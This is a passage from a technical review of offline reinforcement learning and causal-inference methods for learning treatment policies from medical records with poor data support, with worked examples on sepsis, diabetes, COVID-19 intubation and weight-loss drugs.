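where $\hat w$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the posterior and $\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(p)$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. The second square root is the standard deviation of the prediction. The first plays the part of $c$, and it follows from the chosen probability and the size of the model. At 95% it is 2.8 for three parameters and 11.2 for a hundred.

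Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, these lower bounds hold for all histories and treatments at once with the chosen probability. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth, so the problem with the additive model remains.

For a neural network there is no such formula, so the method draws many parameter values at random from the posterior, discards those outside the region and keeps the lowest prediction among the rest. The number of draws therefore also affects how low the bound is. In a model with a hundred parameters, the exact bound lies 11 standard deviations below the average prediction, whereas the lowest of a thousand draws typically lies only about three below it. In the proof, the number of draws grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues varied both the number of draws and the chosen probability, and found the results fairly stable within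 a reasonable range.

In simulations with 500 to 3,000 patients, both the Bayesian method and the earlier one with a tuned penalty beat Q-learning without pessimism when coverage was poor. When coverage was good, the earlier method penalised too heavily and did worse, while the Bayesian method did about as well as Q-learning. Doing well in both cases is the main advantage of a penalty that adapts to the data, since researchers seldom know in advance how good the coverage is.

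On MIMIC-III records with one or two decisions, the Bayesian policy had a higher estimated reward, again from importance sampling, than both Q-learning without pessimism and CQL at its default settings. The policy usually recommended no vasopressor, as the doctors did. For fluids it tended to choose either none or the highest of the five levels, whereas the doctors used the whole range. Pessimism had kept the policy away from unusual vasopressor doses, but its fluid recommendations still differed from ordinary care.

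### Penalising only the reward

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the calculation by leaving out some of the uncertainty. Its example is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain. The device records brain signals every second, but the reward, a score for slowness of movement, is available only every 120 seconds. As a result, there are far more data on how patients change than on how well they are doing.

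The method therefore calculates a lower bound for the reward alone and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from all the records with no further penalty. Each bound needs to hold with high probability only for its own state and treatment, not for all of them at once. Methods that bound the Q-function must repeat the calculation at every round of learning, and according to Zhu and colleagues, correcting for all those rounds makes the bounds far too cautious.

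In return, the method needs better data than POLAR does. The records with rewards must cover the best policy, and all the records together must cover every policy, a condition Zhu and colleagues call semi-coverage. Under this condition, the error from not penalising the model of how patients change shrinks as records without rewards accumulate. They illustrated this with a small grid in which a learner must reach a target square within two steps. A version given the exact effect of each move did slightly better than theirs, but the difference soon faded as they added records without rewards.

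Those extra records came from random moves, so they covered every action. Hospital records without outcomes come from the same doctors and guidelines as the records with them. In the invented unit, ten thousand more patients with blood pressure readings, but whose survival was not recorded, would still include no one who had low pressure all day and went without the drug. Semi-pessimistic learning suits treatments that a device can vary at little risk and outcomes that are costly to measure. Where a guideline removes a treatment from all records, the method does not penalise predictions that have no data behind them.

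## Diabetes treatment and the choice of questions the records can answer

POLAR and similar methods consider every policy and penalise those with little supporting data. Researchers can instead choose a question that the records contain enough data to answer. A large study of type 2 diabetes did this by comparing only rules that doctors had often followed.

### When to intensify diabetes treatment

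Type 2 diabetes tends to get worse, and a drug that controls blood sugar at first may later not be enough. *Targeted Learning with Daily EHR Data* (Sofrygin, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual sequence: metformin first, then a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin, then insulin itself or a third drug taken by mouth. For most patients, doctors aim to keep A1c (or HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar) below 7%. Evidence is inconsistent on whether this target suits everyone, especially patients who need intensive treatment to reach it.

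*Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* (Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues, 2018) compared four treatment rules using the electronic records of 51,179 patients whose A1c was at least 7% when they entered the study. Under each rule, the doctor intensifies treatment the first time a patient's A1c reaches a threshold (7%, 7.5%, 8% or 8.5%) and keeps the patient on the stronger treatment from then on. The outcome was the onset or worsening of albuminuria, a leak of protein into the urine that indicates kidney damage.

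The team chose A1c thresholds over fixed dates, such as intensifying one or two years after entry, because fixed dates can conflict with how doctors usually treat patients. A two-year rule withholds the extra drug even if A1c climbs above 8.5% in the meantime, when the researchers expected most patients to get it. A policy of never intensifying has the same problem for the whole length of the study. A threshold rule avoids it because doctors also consider A1c when they decide, often withholding the drug when A1c is low and giving it when A1c is high.

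The gap for "never intensify" is probably practical in many places. *Clinical inertia in type 2 diabetes management in a middle-income country* cites a systematic review in which the median delay before intensification was over a year in nine of ten studies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain. Delays were shorter at higher A1c levels. Some patients with high A1c therefore go without intensification for a while, but their number shrinks with time. If half of those remaining got the drug each year, one in sixteen would still be without it after four years.

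One patient's record can also count towards several of the four rules. Someone whose A1c stays at 7.2% and who continues the old treatment is following the 7.5%, 8% and 8.5% rules. The 7% rule had the least data. It meant intensifying treatment at once, because everyone entered with an A1c of at least 7%.

Kreif and colleagues divided the records into 90-day periods and weighted the patients who followed each rule. This gave 651,250 observations over the first two years, one for each combination of patient, rule and period. The team scaled the weights so that most lay between 0.5 and 1. Only 13 weights exceeded 40, and none reached 100.

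Before weighting, rates of albuminuria were similar under the four rules. After weighting, the risk was almost always lower with a lower threshold, and the evidence for this was strong. Doctors presumably intensified treatment sooner in patients who were doing badly, which hid the benefit in the unweighted comparison. The benefit may not extend to other outcomes. *Impact of specific glucose-control strategies on microvascular and macrovascular outcomes* compared intensification strategies in 58,000 adults, and HealthDay reported in 2013 that the lower thresholds did not reduce heart attacks over four years.

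### Adding a schedule of blood tests

A threshold rule works differently for patients whose A1c is tested every three months than for those tested once a year. Kreif and colleagues therefore combined each of the four thresholds with four testing schedules, ranging from every quarter to every fourth quarter. A patient now had to match both the treatment rule and the exact schedule. For most combinations, this requirement excluded about 8,000 patients in the first quarter and at least 20,000 in the second. After a year and a half, no combination had more than a few patients left.

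The team then relaxed the schedule to allow extra tests, but the rule ignored their results. This roughly doubled the number of usable observations, but it brought back the problem that the thresholds had avoided. If an extra test shows a very high A1c, the relaxed rule still requires the doctor to do nothing until the next scheduled test, and few doctors would wait. Among the schedules that did not require a test every quarter, the share of observations with weights above 40 nearly tripled, from 14 in 553,369 to 89 in 1,194,952.

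Ignoring the extra tests is also valid only if a test affects health through treatment alone. This may not hold, since a patient who sees a bad result might change their diet. If it did hold, the testing schedule should have made no difference to the outcome under the 7% rule, which gives everyone the drug at once, but Kreif and colleagues found signs that the schedule did make a difference.

### Realistic rules

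The diabetes team found rules with support by thinking about how doctors decide. Van der Laan and Petersen proposed in 2007 to build support into a rule by calculation. Their "realistic" rules recommend a treatment only if its propensity reaches a chosen minimum $\alpha$. With two treatments and a target treatment $a^*$, the rule is

$$d(h) = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } P(A = a^* \mid H = h) \ge \alpha, \\ \text{the other treatment} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

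In the invented intensive care unit, take "never treat" as the target and set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Treatment then changes only for patients whose history leads to the empty cell, who now receive the evening drug. Every term in the g-formula now has data:

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 80\% + 0.16 \times 90\% + 0.24 \times 70\% = 86.7\%.$$

Survival under the original "never treat" policy could have been anywhere from 69.9% to 93.9%. The realistic version gives a single survival rate, almost the same as the 86.6% under the doctors' treatment.

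The choice of $\alpha$ can change the policy considerably. At 0.3, every patient with low pressure on the rule's path has too small a propensity of going untreated, so the rule gives all of them the drug. "Never treat" becomes "treat when low", with 88.5% survival. Reporting only the target and the result could badly mislead readers, so an analyst should also report how many patients the rule moved off the target and who they were.

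### Multiplying the odds of treatment

A realistic rule still gives or withholds a treatment outright. Kennedy suggested a gentler change in 2019, the incremental intervention, which multiplies each patient's odds of treatment by a number $\delta$. If $\pi$ is the patient's propensity, the new probability of treatment is

$$q = \frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

With $\delta = 2$, a propensity of 0.5 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.039. Propensities of 0 and 1 do not change, so patients whom doctors always treat the same way keep their treatment, and the calculation needs no positivity assumption.

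The weights also stay small. A treated patient gets the weight $q/\pi$ and an untreated one the weight $(1-q)/(1-\pi)$, which work out to

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

The denominator is an average of $\delta$ and 1, with weights $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, so it lies between them. The first fraction therefore lies between 1 and $\delta$, and the second between 1 and $1/\delta$, so no weight can exceed the larger of $\delta$ and $1/\delta$. For $\delta = 2$ the limit is 2, even for a treated patient with a propensity of one in a million.

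The weights multiply across decisions, so 18 decisions with $\delta = 2$ allow a weight of up to $2^{18}$, or 262,144. Typical weights are far smaller. If every patient has a propensity of 0.5 at each decision, the effective sample size after 18 decisions is about 15% of the number of patients. With the same propensities, only about 4 patients in a million would have treatments that match a rule prescribing a fixed treatment at each decision.

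The drawback is that the intervention changes little. In the invented unit, doubling the odds of the drug at both decisions gives 86.2% survival and halving them gives 86.7%, compared with 86.6% under the doctors. No single value of $\delta$ gets survival above 87%, because the better policy, "treat when low", gives the drug more often to some patients and less often to others.

### Learning whose odds to change

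Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, let $\delta$ depend on the patient's characteristics $x$ and search for the function $\delta(x)$ with the best average outcome. For a single decision, the value of such a policy is

$$V = E\bigl[q(X)\,\mu_1(X) + \{1-q(X)\}\,\mu_0(X)\bigr],$$

where $q(x)$ is the new probability of treatment, calculated as before but with $\delta(x)$ in place of $\delta$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average outcomes of similar patients with and without treatment. If doctors never treat some kind of patient, $q$ is zero and $\mu_1$ drops out, so it does not matter that the records cannot supply it. In the invented unit, a large $\delta$ for patients with low pressure and a tiny one for patients with normal pressure would come close to "treat when low".

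The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 people in two groups. At average values of the other characteristics, about 29% of one group and about 2% of the other received the treatment, which helped the rarely treated group more. The learned policy had to treat both groups about equally often, a fairness constraint called demographic parity, so it could not simply follow past practice. Over 100 repetitions, three standard ways of learning a yes-or-no rule performed worst, and the weighting method among them broke down whenever an estimated propensity was exactly zero. Of the three versions of the new method, the one based only on weights gave widely varying results. The version based on a model of outcomes and the one that corrects such a model with weights performed best.

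A second experiment used hospital records of American diabetes patients, with a fairness constraint based on race. These records contain a real positivity violation, so the true effect of the missing treatments is unknown, and Zhao and colleagues had to simulate the outcomes with a formula. The new method again did better than the standard ones, which shows that it can find a good policy when the answer is known, but not which diabetes patients need more medication.

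Letting the search choose $\delta(x)$ also weakens the limit on the weights. Raising a propensity from 0.02 to 0.9 requires a $\delta$ of 441 and gives each treated patient of that kind a weight of 45. The formula remains valid, but the estimate depends on very few people, as it did for the rare doses in sepsis. A cap on $\delta(x)$ would prevent this and keep the policy closer to what doctors already do. The method handles one decision with two treatments, and Zhao and colleagues leave repeated decisions to future work.

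### Shifting the treatment a patient would have received

Many treatments have more than two levels, and doctors can start them on any day. Modified treatment policies deal with both by slightly changing the treatment that a patient would otherwise have received at that moment, called the natural value of treatment. Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2024), in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, give the example of shortening lung operations by 15 minutes if they would have lasted more than an hour. The policy leaves shorter operations unchanged because there are no records of operations 15 minutes shorter than the shortest one.

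Their main example concerns 3,059 patients with COVID-19 in three New York hospitals in the spring of 2020. The team asked whether survival would have changed if each patient who needed a ventilator had been intubated (put on the ventilator through a tube in the windpipe) one day later, with oxygen by less invasive means in between. They chose this question because intubating everyone on a fixed day makes no medical sense, and a threshold such as a certain oxygen level fits poorly when doctors' criteria varied with their training, hospital policy and the supply of ventilators.

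The estimated 14-day mortality was 21.1% with the actual timing (95% interval 19.3% to 22.9%) and 21.9% with a one-day delay (20.2% to 23.6%). The intervals overlap widely, so there is little evidence that the delay changes mortality much. The estimates provide little information about longer delays.

Positivity is a weaker requirement here. For every patient whom doctors intubated on a given day, there must be similar patients whom they did not intubate that day. This will often be true, but it is unlikely for a patient who suddenly stops breathing. Hoffman and colleagues note that researchers can rewrite the policy so that it does not change treatment for such patients. They add that the data may still lack some comparable patients by chance, and that the rewritten question must still be worth asking.

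A modified treatment policy requires more information in another respect. Besides the usual confounders, researchers must have measured anything that influences both the current treatment decision and later ones. For example, a week-long ventilator shortage at one hospital would affect several decisions in a row, so the analysis would have to include it.

### Trimming, overlap weights and flips

For a single decision, researchers often handle weak support by changing the group of patients they study. Trimming excludes patients whose propensity $\pi$ is close to 0 or 1. Overlap weighting keeps everyone but multiplies each patient's contribution by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest for patients who were about equally likely to receive either treatment and zero for those whom doctors always treat the same way.

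The morning decision in the invented unit shows how much this can change the answer. The table gives survival with and without the morning drug when doctors treat patients as usual that evening.

| Morning pressure | Patients | Propensity | Survived with drug | Survived without | Difference (points) | Overlap weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 600 | 0.10 | 88.3% | 93.3% | −5 | 0.09 |
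| low | 400 | 0.75 | 77% | 78% | −1 | 0.19 |

Averaged over all thousand patients, the drug lowers survival by 3.4 points. With overlap weights the figure is 2.7 points, because patients with low pressure make up 58% of the weight instead of 40%. Trimming patients with propensities below 0.15 leaves only those with low pressure, and the figure is 1 point. All three figures are correct, but they describe different populations.

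When treatment decisions are repeated, trimming on patients' initial characteristics does not remove gaps that open later. McClean and Díaz (2025) explain in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* that trimming on later measurements is not a simple solution either, because earlier treatment has already affected those measurements, and selecting patients by them can introduce bias.

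*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* proposes changing the treatments instead. The researcher picks a target, such as treatment at every decision. At each decision, a patient who would receive the target treatment anyway keeps it. Any other patient switches to the target with probability $f$, which depends on the patient's history so far. If $\pi$ is the propensity of the target treatment, the patient ends up receiving it with probability

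$$Q = \pi + f\,(1-\pi).$$

Setting $f$ to 1 for everyone gives the ordinary target policy. If $f$ is zero wherever $\pi$ is zero, nobody has to receive a treatment that similar patients never got. The table compares several choices of $f$ with the rules discussed above when the target is to give the treatment.

| Rule | New probability if $\pi = 0$ | If $\pi = 0.02$ | If $\pi = 0.5$ | Largest weight at one decision |
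|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds | 0 | 0.039 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Realistic rule, minimum 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Flip with trimming at 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| Flip with overlap weights | 0 | 0.039 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Flip with smooth trimming | 0 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 21 |

Smooth trimming uses $f = 1 - e^{-20\pi}$, which rises quickly from 0 to nearly 1 without a sharp cut-off. With a sharp cut-off, a tiny error in an estimated propensity can move a patient from one side to the other, and the usual guarantees for confidence intervals no longer apply. The table also shows the main choice, which is between methods that keep weights small but stay close to present practice (overlap weights and doubled odds) and methods that come close to the target for most patients but have larger weights (trimming and realistic rules).

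Researchers measure a treatment effect by comparing two flip interventions with opposite targets, such as always treating and never treating. Dividing the difference in average outcome by the average difference in the share of patients treated gives the effect per unit of additional treatment. For a single decision, this is exactly the trimmed or overlap-weighted effect, so flips also provide a policy that corresponds to these familiar averages.

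The published example comes from economics and compares always belonging to a trade union with never belonging, using yearly records of 545 workers from 1980 to 1983. Some workers had almost no chance of being members. With smooth trimming, average yearly membership under the two interventions still differed by 0.92 out of a possible 1, so the comparison stayed close to the original question. The estimated effect of membership on 1983 wages was an increase of about 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%, though unmeasured differences between members and other workers could explain part of this.

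McClean and Díaz, who had both worked on flip interventions, point out a weakness in them. An early flip can change a patient's health, which changes later propensities and therefore later flips. Suppose that always treating and never treating would give every patient the same outcome, but stopping halfway does harm. Some patients in the "always treat" group might reach a point where the drug has no support in the records, and so stop halfway. The comparison would then show a difference between always treating and never treating, although the two are equally good.

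McClean and Díaz's alternative weights each patient by how likely doctors were to follow both policies at every step, and compares the outcomes of the two policies directly. The result is zero when the two outcomes are the same. But the weight depends on how the same patient's health would develop under each of two courses of treatment, and no one can observe both. This means no hospital could apply such a rule and no trial could test it. The result can also be zero despite a real effect if the two policies lead to patient histories with nothing in common. McClean and Díaz do not recommend one approach over the other, but flips are the better choice for a hospital that wants to change its practice, because doctors could carry them out.

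### What the changed question leaves unanswered

Jensen, Lange and colleagues studied the control of blood oxygen in ventilated intensive care patients. They found, with support from simulations, that trimming patients and softening the policy both help to restore positivity. They also found that both methods change the quantity being estimated, because trimming changes which patients the estimate covers and softening changes the treatment they would receive.

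They also suggest recording at each decision whether doctors could change the treatment. Being unable to change it often affects both the treatment and the outcome, so an analysis that leaves this out can be confounded. The records of the children with HIV lacked this information.

Readers can easily mistake a changed question for the original one. In the invented unit, the realistic version of "never treat" still gives the drug to the sixty patients with low pressure all day, as do all incremental interventions and all flips that respect their propensity of zero. The rule's 86.7% survival might suggest that the drug makes little difference overall, but it doesn't show whether the drug helped these patients. Their treatment stays the same because there is nothing to compare it with, and a reader could easily take this as a recommendation to continue.

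The diabetes study has the same limit. It can show that intensifying treatment at an A1c of 7% protects the kidneys better than waiting until 8.5%, but not how a patient whose A1c has reached 10% would have fared without the stronger treatment, because all four rules give it to such patients. To answer that question, researchers would have to accept a range of possible answers or run a trial.

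## Ranges instead of single estimates for unsupported treatments

Researchers who do not want to change their question can report the full range of answers consistent with the records. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. In the invented intensive care unit, for example, survival under "never treat" is somewhere between 69.9% and 93.9%.

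### The range without further assumptions

Suppose a policy has support for 70% of patients, and their average outcome under it is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. No patient like the other 30% received the treatment that the policy would give them, so their average could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy's value therefore lies between

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.56 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.86.$$

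The width of the range, 0.30, is the share of patients without support. Suppose the outcome is survival and all the supported patients received the policy's treatment. With a thousand patients, sampling error would widen the range to about 0.53 to 0.88. With a million, the range would be 0.56 to 0.86, and adding more patients would not narrow it. By contrast, the lower bounds that POLAR and similar methods calculate for small samples rise as the number of patients grows.

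The same reasoning applies to the difference between two treatments. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, treat patients as unsupported if their propensity is too close to 0 or 1, and bound the effect using the worst and best possible values for the missing outcomes. Suppose doctors always give a drug to 10% of patients, 70% of whom survive. Among the other 90%, survival is 80% with the drug and 60% without it, which adds 18 points to the average effect. The 10% add −3 points if all of them would have survived without the drug, and 7 points if none would have. The drug therefore raises survival by between 15 and 25 points, whatever would have happened to the 10% without it.

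If the doctors' reasons for treating are unknown, the worst-case range for the effect always includes zero, as Susmann and colleagues point out. The range therefore cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms. A gap in support, by contrast, leaves the effect uncertain only for the patients in the gap, provided that the records include every confounder.

Medical knowledge can narrow a range further. In the invented unit, survival under "treat when low" is 88.5%, which lies inside the range for "never treat". Now assume that the evening drug does no harm, on average, to the sixty patients who had low pressure all day. Since 70% of them survived with it, at most 70% would have survived without it, and "never treat" would save at most

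$$0.699 + 0.24 \times 0.70 = 86.7\%.$$

"Treat when low" is then the better policy, although survival under "never treat" is still uncertain by almost 17 points.

### Assuming that similar patients respond similarly

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that the average outcome of a treatment changes only gradually from one kind of patient to the next. If $\mu(x)$ is the average outcome of patients with characteristics $x$, and $d$ measures how different two patients are, the assumption is

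$$|\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)| \le L\, d(x_1, x_2).$$

The number $L$ limits how fast the outcome can change. Each supported patient $j$ then implies a lower limit for an unsupported patient $i$, and the highest of these limits is the one that counts:

$$\mu(x_i) \ge \max_{j \text{ supported}} \bigl[\hat\mu(x_j) - L\, d(x_i, x_j)\bigr].$$

The upper limit is calculated the same way, but with a plus sign and a minimum. Khan and colleagues prove that no tighter range is possible under this assumption alone.

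Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients aged 70 or younger, who make up 70% of all patients. Their average survival is 80%, and it falls slowly with age to 75% at 70. A policy would give the drug to everyone. Half of the older patients are 75 and half are 80. If survival with the drug can change by at most two percentage points per year of age, it lies between 65% and 85% at 75, and between 55% and 95% at 80. The table shows how the range for the whole policy depends on this limit.

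| Largest change per year of age | Survival at 75 | Survival at 80 | Survival under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70–80% | 65–85% | 76.3–80.8% |
| 2 points | 65–85% | 55–95% | 74.0–83.0% |
| 4 points | 55–95% | 35–100% | 69.5–85.3% |
| no limit | 0–100% | 0–100% | 56.0–86.0% |

Khan and colleagues advise hospitals to decide what the policy must achieve and then work out how large $L$ could be before the policy might fall short, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. If survival without the policy is 72%, the policy will do at least as well provided survival changes by no more than about 2.9 percentage points per year of age, and a geriatrician can assess whether that limit is plausible.

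The records can show that a value of $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. If survival among treated patients changes by three points per year anywhere in the data, a limit of two is too small, and survival could change even faster outside the data. This is a serious worry when the gap comes from a guideline. Guidelines usually exclude patients who are expected to respond differently, so the outcome may change most steeply just where the records stop.

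Defining the distance between patients also requires judgement. When each patient has dozens of measurements, most patients are far apart, so the range is hardly narrower than it would be without assumptions.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on visits to a Yahoo news page, where the site had chosen the articles at random, so the true answer was known approximately. They removed records to imitate a site that never showed certain articles to certain visitors. A fitted model overestimated how often visitors would click under the policy of interest. With $L=1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those without the smoothness assumption, and they widened as the model's error grew.

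### How irregular outcomes would have to be

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, vary $L$ to test how robust a finding is. They use ordinary confidence intervals for the supported patients and worst-case ones for the others, and raise $L$ until the finding no longer holds. They judge whether that value is plausible by comparing it with how steeply the fitted outcome changes between pairs of supported patients.

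The comparison is only a guide. In their simulated example, the intervals reliably contained the true effect for the unsupported group when $L$ was at the 95th percentile of those slopes. The 80th percentile was enough in data from an experiment on bonuses for unemployed people who found work, after much of the overlap had been removed. Trimming did badly in both cases, and its intervals contained the effect for the whole population less and less often as the overlap got worse.

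Trimmed intervals can miss the effect for the whole population more often as samples grow. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of gaps and found that trimmed intervals contained this effect 37% of the time with 500 patients and 5% of the time with 5,000. With more patients, the intervals narrowed around the effect in a different population, the patients left after trimming.

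Koo and colleagues also show how using a range can change a real study's conclusion. They estimated how lower pesticide use near the homes of 259 women in California's Salinas Valley would affect their risk of high blood pressure. Farmers tend to use several pesticides in the same places, so reducing all seven classes together produces combinations that occur in the data. Even with a 20% reduction, at least 97% of the women stayed within the supported region, and a standard analysis and the ranges gave similar results.

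When only one class, the neonicotinoids, was reduced, by contrast, a 5% reduction left a quarter of the women with a combination outside the region, and a 20% reduction left nearly half. The standard analysis found a lower risk of high blood pressure for every reduction of 8% or more. With ranges that let the risk change by at most 15 percentage points per standard deviation of a characteristic, the interval included zero effect for reductions of 12% or more. The apparent benefit of large reductions had come from predictions for combinations that hardly any woman had experienced. The study adjusted only for age and education, so neither analysis is good evidence about pesticides, but the difference between them shows the effect of extrapolation.

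### Stopping a weight-loss drug that works

A smoothness limit uses no knowledge of how the body works, whereas *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) extrapolates from such knowledge. Its running example is GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of weight-loss drugs. About half of the patients who start one for obesity stop within a year, and in withdrawal trials patients regained most of the lost weight within a year of stopping.

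A doctor who sees a patient six months into treatment may want to know what would happen if the patient stopped now. Patients who have lost a lot of weight and have no side effects almost never stop at that point, so the records contain no comparable patients who did. In Cao's simulated cohort, this group is the patients who had lost at least 12% of their weight without stomach or bowel symptoms, and it makes up about a tenth of the cohort.

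Cao's method uses a digital twin, a computer model of a patient that researchers can run forward under different treatments. The twin combines an equation for body weight with a learned part for whatever the equation misses. The equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\Bigl[P u + \{\beta + k(u)\}\,x\Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the change in weight since the start of treatment, and $u$ is the exposure to the drug, which is 1 during treatment and falls to 0 once the drug has worn off. The drug lowers daily intake by $P$ calories. For each kilogram lost, the body burns $\beta$ fewer calories a day, and appetite rises by $k$ calories a day, though by less on the drug. $\rho$ is the energy stored in a kilogram of body weight.

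Weight stops changing when the bracket is zero. If $P$ is 800, $\beta$ is 24 and the drug halves $k$ from 95 to 47.5, a patient ends up about 11 kg lighter ($800/71.5$). Without the drug, the bracket is zero only at $x=0$, so the equation predicts that all the weight eventually returns. According to a meta-analysis that Cao cites, regain levels off at about three quarters of the loss. The learned part has to account for the quarter that doesn't return.

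For patients who never stop the drug, the twin estimates the drug's effect from their own weight loss. It estimates how strong their appetite would be without the drug from their weight before treatment and from similar patients who did stop. The equation connects these estimates, so the result is reliable only if the equation is accurate.

### What double robustness protects

For supported patients, Cao corrects the twin's prediction with a doubly robust method. The estimate approaches the right answer if, at every decision, either the twin or the propensity model, which predicts who stops, is right. The remaining bias at each decision is roughly the relative error in the propensity times the error in the twin. If the propensity is off by 10% and the twin by two points of weight loss at one decision, the bias from that decision is about 0.2 points.

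Doubly robust estimates can still be biased if both models are badly wrong, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. Double robustness also does not remove confounding by unrecorded reasons for stopping treatment, such as loss of insurance. It does nothing for patients without support, because the records contain no outcomes for measuring and correcting prediction errors.

Cao tested the method on 200 simulated datasets of 2,000 patients, with four twins fitted to the same records. For supported patients, the twins' own predictions were 0.06 to 1.37 points off the true average weight loss of 4.03%. After the correction, none was off by more than about 0.04 points, and the typical spread between them fell from 0.66 to 0.03. The correction therefore worked as intended, even for the two twins that were badly wrong. But the test was favourable, because the models of patients'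 decisions had nearly the same form as the rule that generated those decisions. The simulation does not show how much the correction helps when those models are wrong too.

For the unsupported tenth, the method reports the range from the lowest to the highest answer among all twins that fit the records and whose learned part is no larger than a limit $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ assumes the equation is exactly right. As $\epsilon$ grows, the range approaches the one without assumptions.

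The true average loss in this group was 5.67%. A regression that extrapolated in a straight line from the supported patients was off by half a percentage point, with nothing to indicate a problem. When $\epsilon$ was a quarter of its true size or less, no twin fitted the records in any of the 200 datasets, so the method ruled those values out. When $\epsilon$ was at least half its true size, the range contained the true average loss in at least 99.5% of datasets and was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points wide. The ranges were narrower when the equation correctly specified which patient characteristics could affect each of its parts.

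Even the wide ranges are enough to answer the doctor's main question. A three-point range that contains 5.67% cannot extend beyond about 8.7%, and these patients had lost at least 12% by the sixth month, so on average they would regain a good part of their loss. The range adds only 0.3 points of uncertainty to the average over all patients, because it applies to a tenth of them.

The method has not been applied to real patients, and the simulated weight changes followed a pattern that the twin could represent. Real physiology may depart from the equation in ways that no twin in the collection allows for. Cao suggests testing the limit on $\epsilon$ when practice changes, for example when a shortage forces patients to stop a treatment they would otherwise have continued, by checking whether ranges calculated from the earlier records contain what happened. This test can show that $\epsilon$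 was too small, but not that it is large enough. In the simulation, it ruled out nothing beyond what the fit to the earlier records had already ruled out.

### Intervals for a sepsis benchmark

ICU-Sepsis, the simulated sepsis unit, gives any dose with too few records the average effect of the doses that have enough. The software also offers a rule under which any dose with too few records kills the patient. Alif and colleagues compared the two rules. Under the averaging rule, 78.0% of patients survive with random doses and 78.2% with the doctors' doses. Under the death rule, 0.8% survive with random doses and 41.6% with the doctors' doses.

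Since death is the worst outcome, the death rule gives a lower limit on survival, whatever the missing doses do. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if the missing doses are no better than the average of the doses they are compared with. Without that assumption, the upper limit is the survival rate if every missing dose cured the patient. The table shows these three limits for some of the policies that Alif and colleagues tested. BCQ appears in two versions, with and without a ban on the missing doses.

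| Policy | Missing doses kill | Missing doses are average | Missing doses cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without missing doses | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, missing doses banned | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, missing doses allowed | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random doses | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Alif and colleagues count a comparison between two policies as settled if one policy's lower limit is above the other's upper limit. They ran 20 learning methods, which produced 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. More than half of the comparisons were settled without any assumption about hidden benefit, but almost all of these were between two policies that never use the missing doses and so have only one possible value each.

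When at least one policy used the missing doses, only 6.6% of comparisons held up. The share rose to 46.3% under the assumption of no hidden benefit, but fell to 24.9% when a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit was allowed. For the BCQ policy that may use missing doses, that tenth equals only 0.4 points of survival. A ranking that changes with such a small allowance depends more on the rule for filling the gaps than on the patients' records.

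Without the assumption, none of the 19 policies in a separate fixed set was certain to beat the doctors. The doctors' range is wide only because the benchmark leaves out the outcomes of their rarer doses, so this finding concerns the benchmark more than the hospital. Because the hospital recorded those outcomes, and 77% of its patients survived, a comparison with current practice needs a range only for the new policy.

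Some results from simulators with known answers were more encouraging. In a sepsis simulator, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong when the effects of the well-recorded doses were known exactly. When the researchers had to estimate those effects from simulated patients, about one in ten was wrong, mostly in comparisons between policies that never used the missing doses. When they also removed diabetes status from the state, 43.7% were wrong. Intervals for missing doses do not correct for small samples or missing confounders.

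### Deciding when ranges overlap

Suppose 78% of a hospital's patients survive under current practice, and between 74% and 83% would survive under the policy for older patients in the earlier example. The hospital can keep its current practice because it knows the results. It can also choose the policy with the best worst case, which here is also current practice, since 74% is below 78%.

The worst-case rule protects against new harm but does not count missed benefit. The hospital could lose up to four points by adopting the policy and miss up to five by refusing it, so minimising the largest possible regret would mean adopting it. Many doctors would reasonably object that harm from an untested treatment matters more than a missed benefit, but the records cannot show how much more.

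Choosing by worst cases is more useful when several treatments have ranges. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes a method that uses one part of the data to estimate lower and upper limits for each treatment and kind of patient, then learns the policy with the smallest worst-case risk. The worst-case guarantee depends on the limits being valid and accurately estimated.

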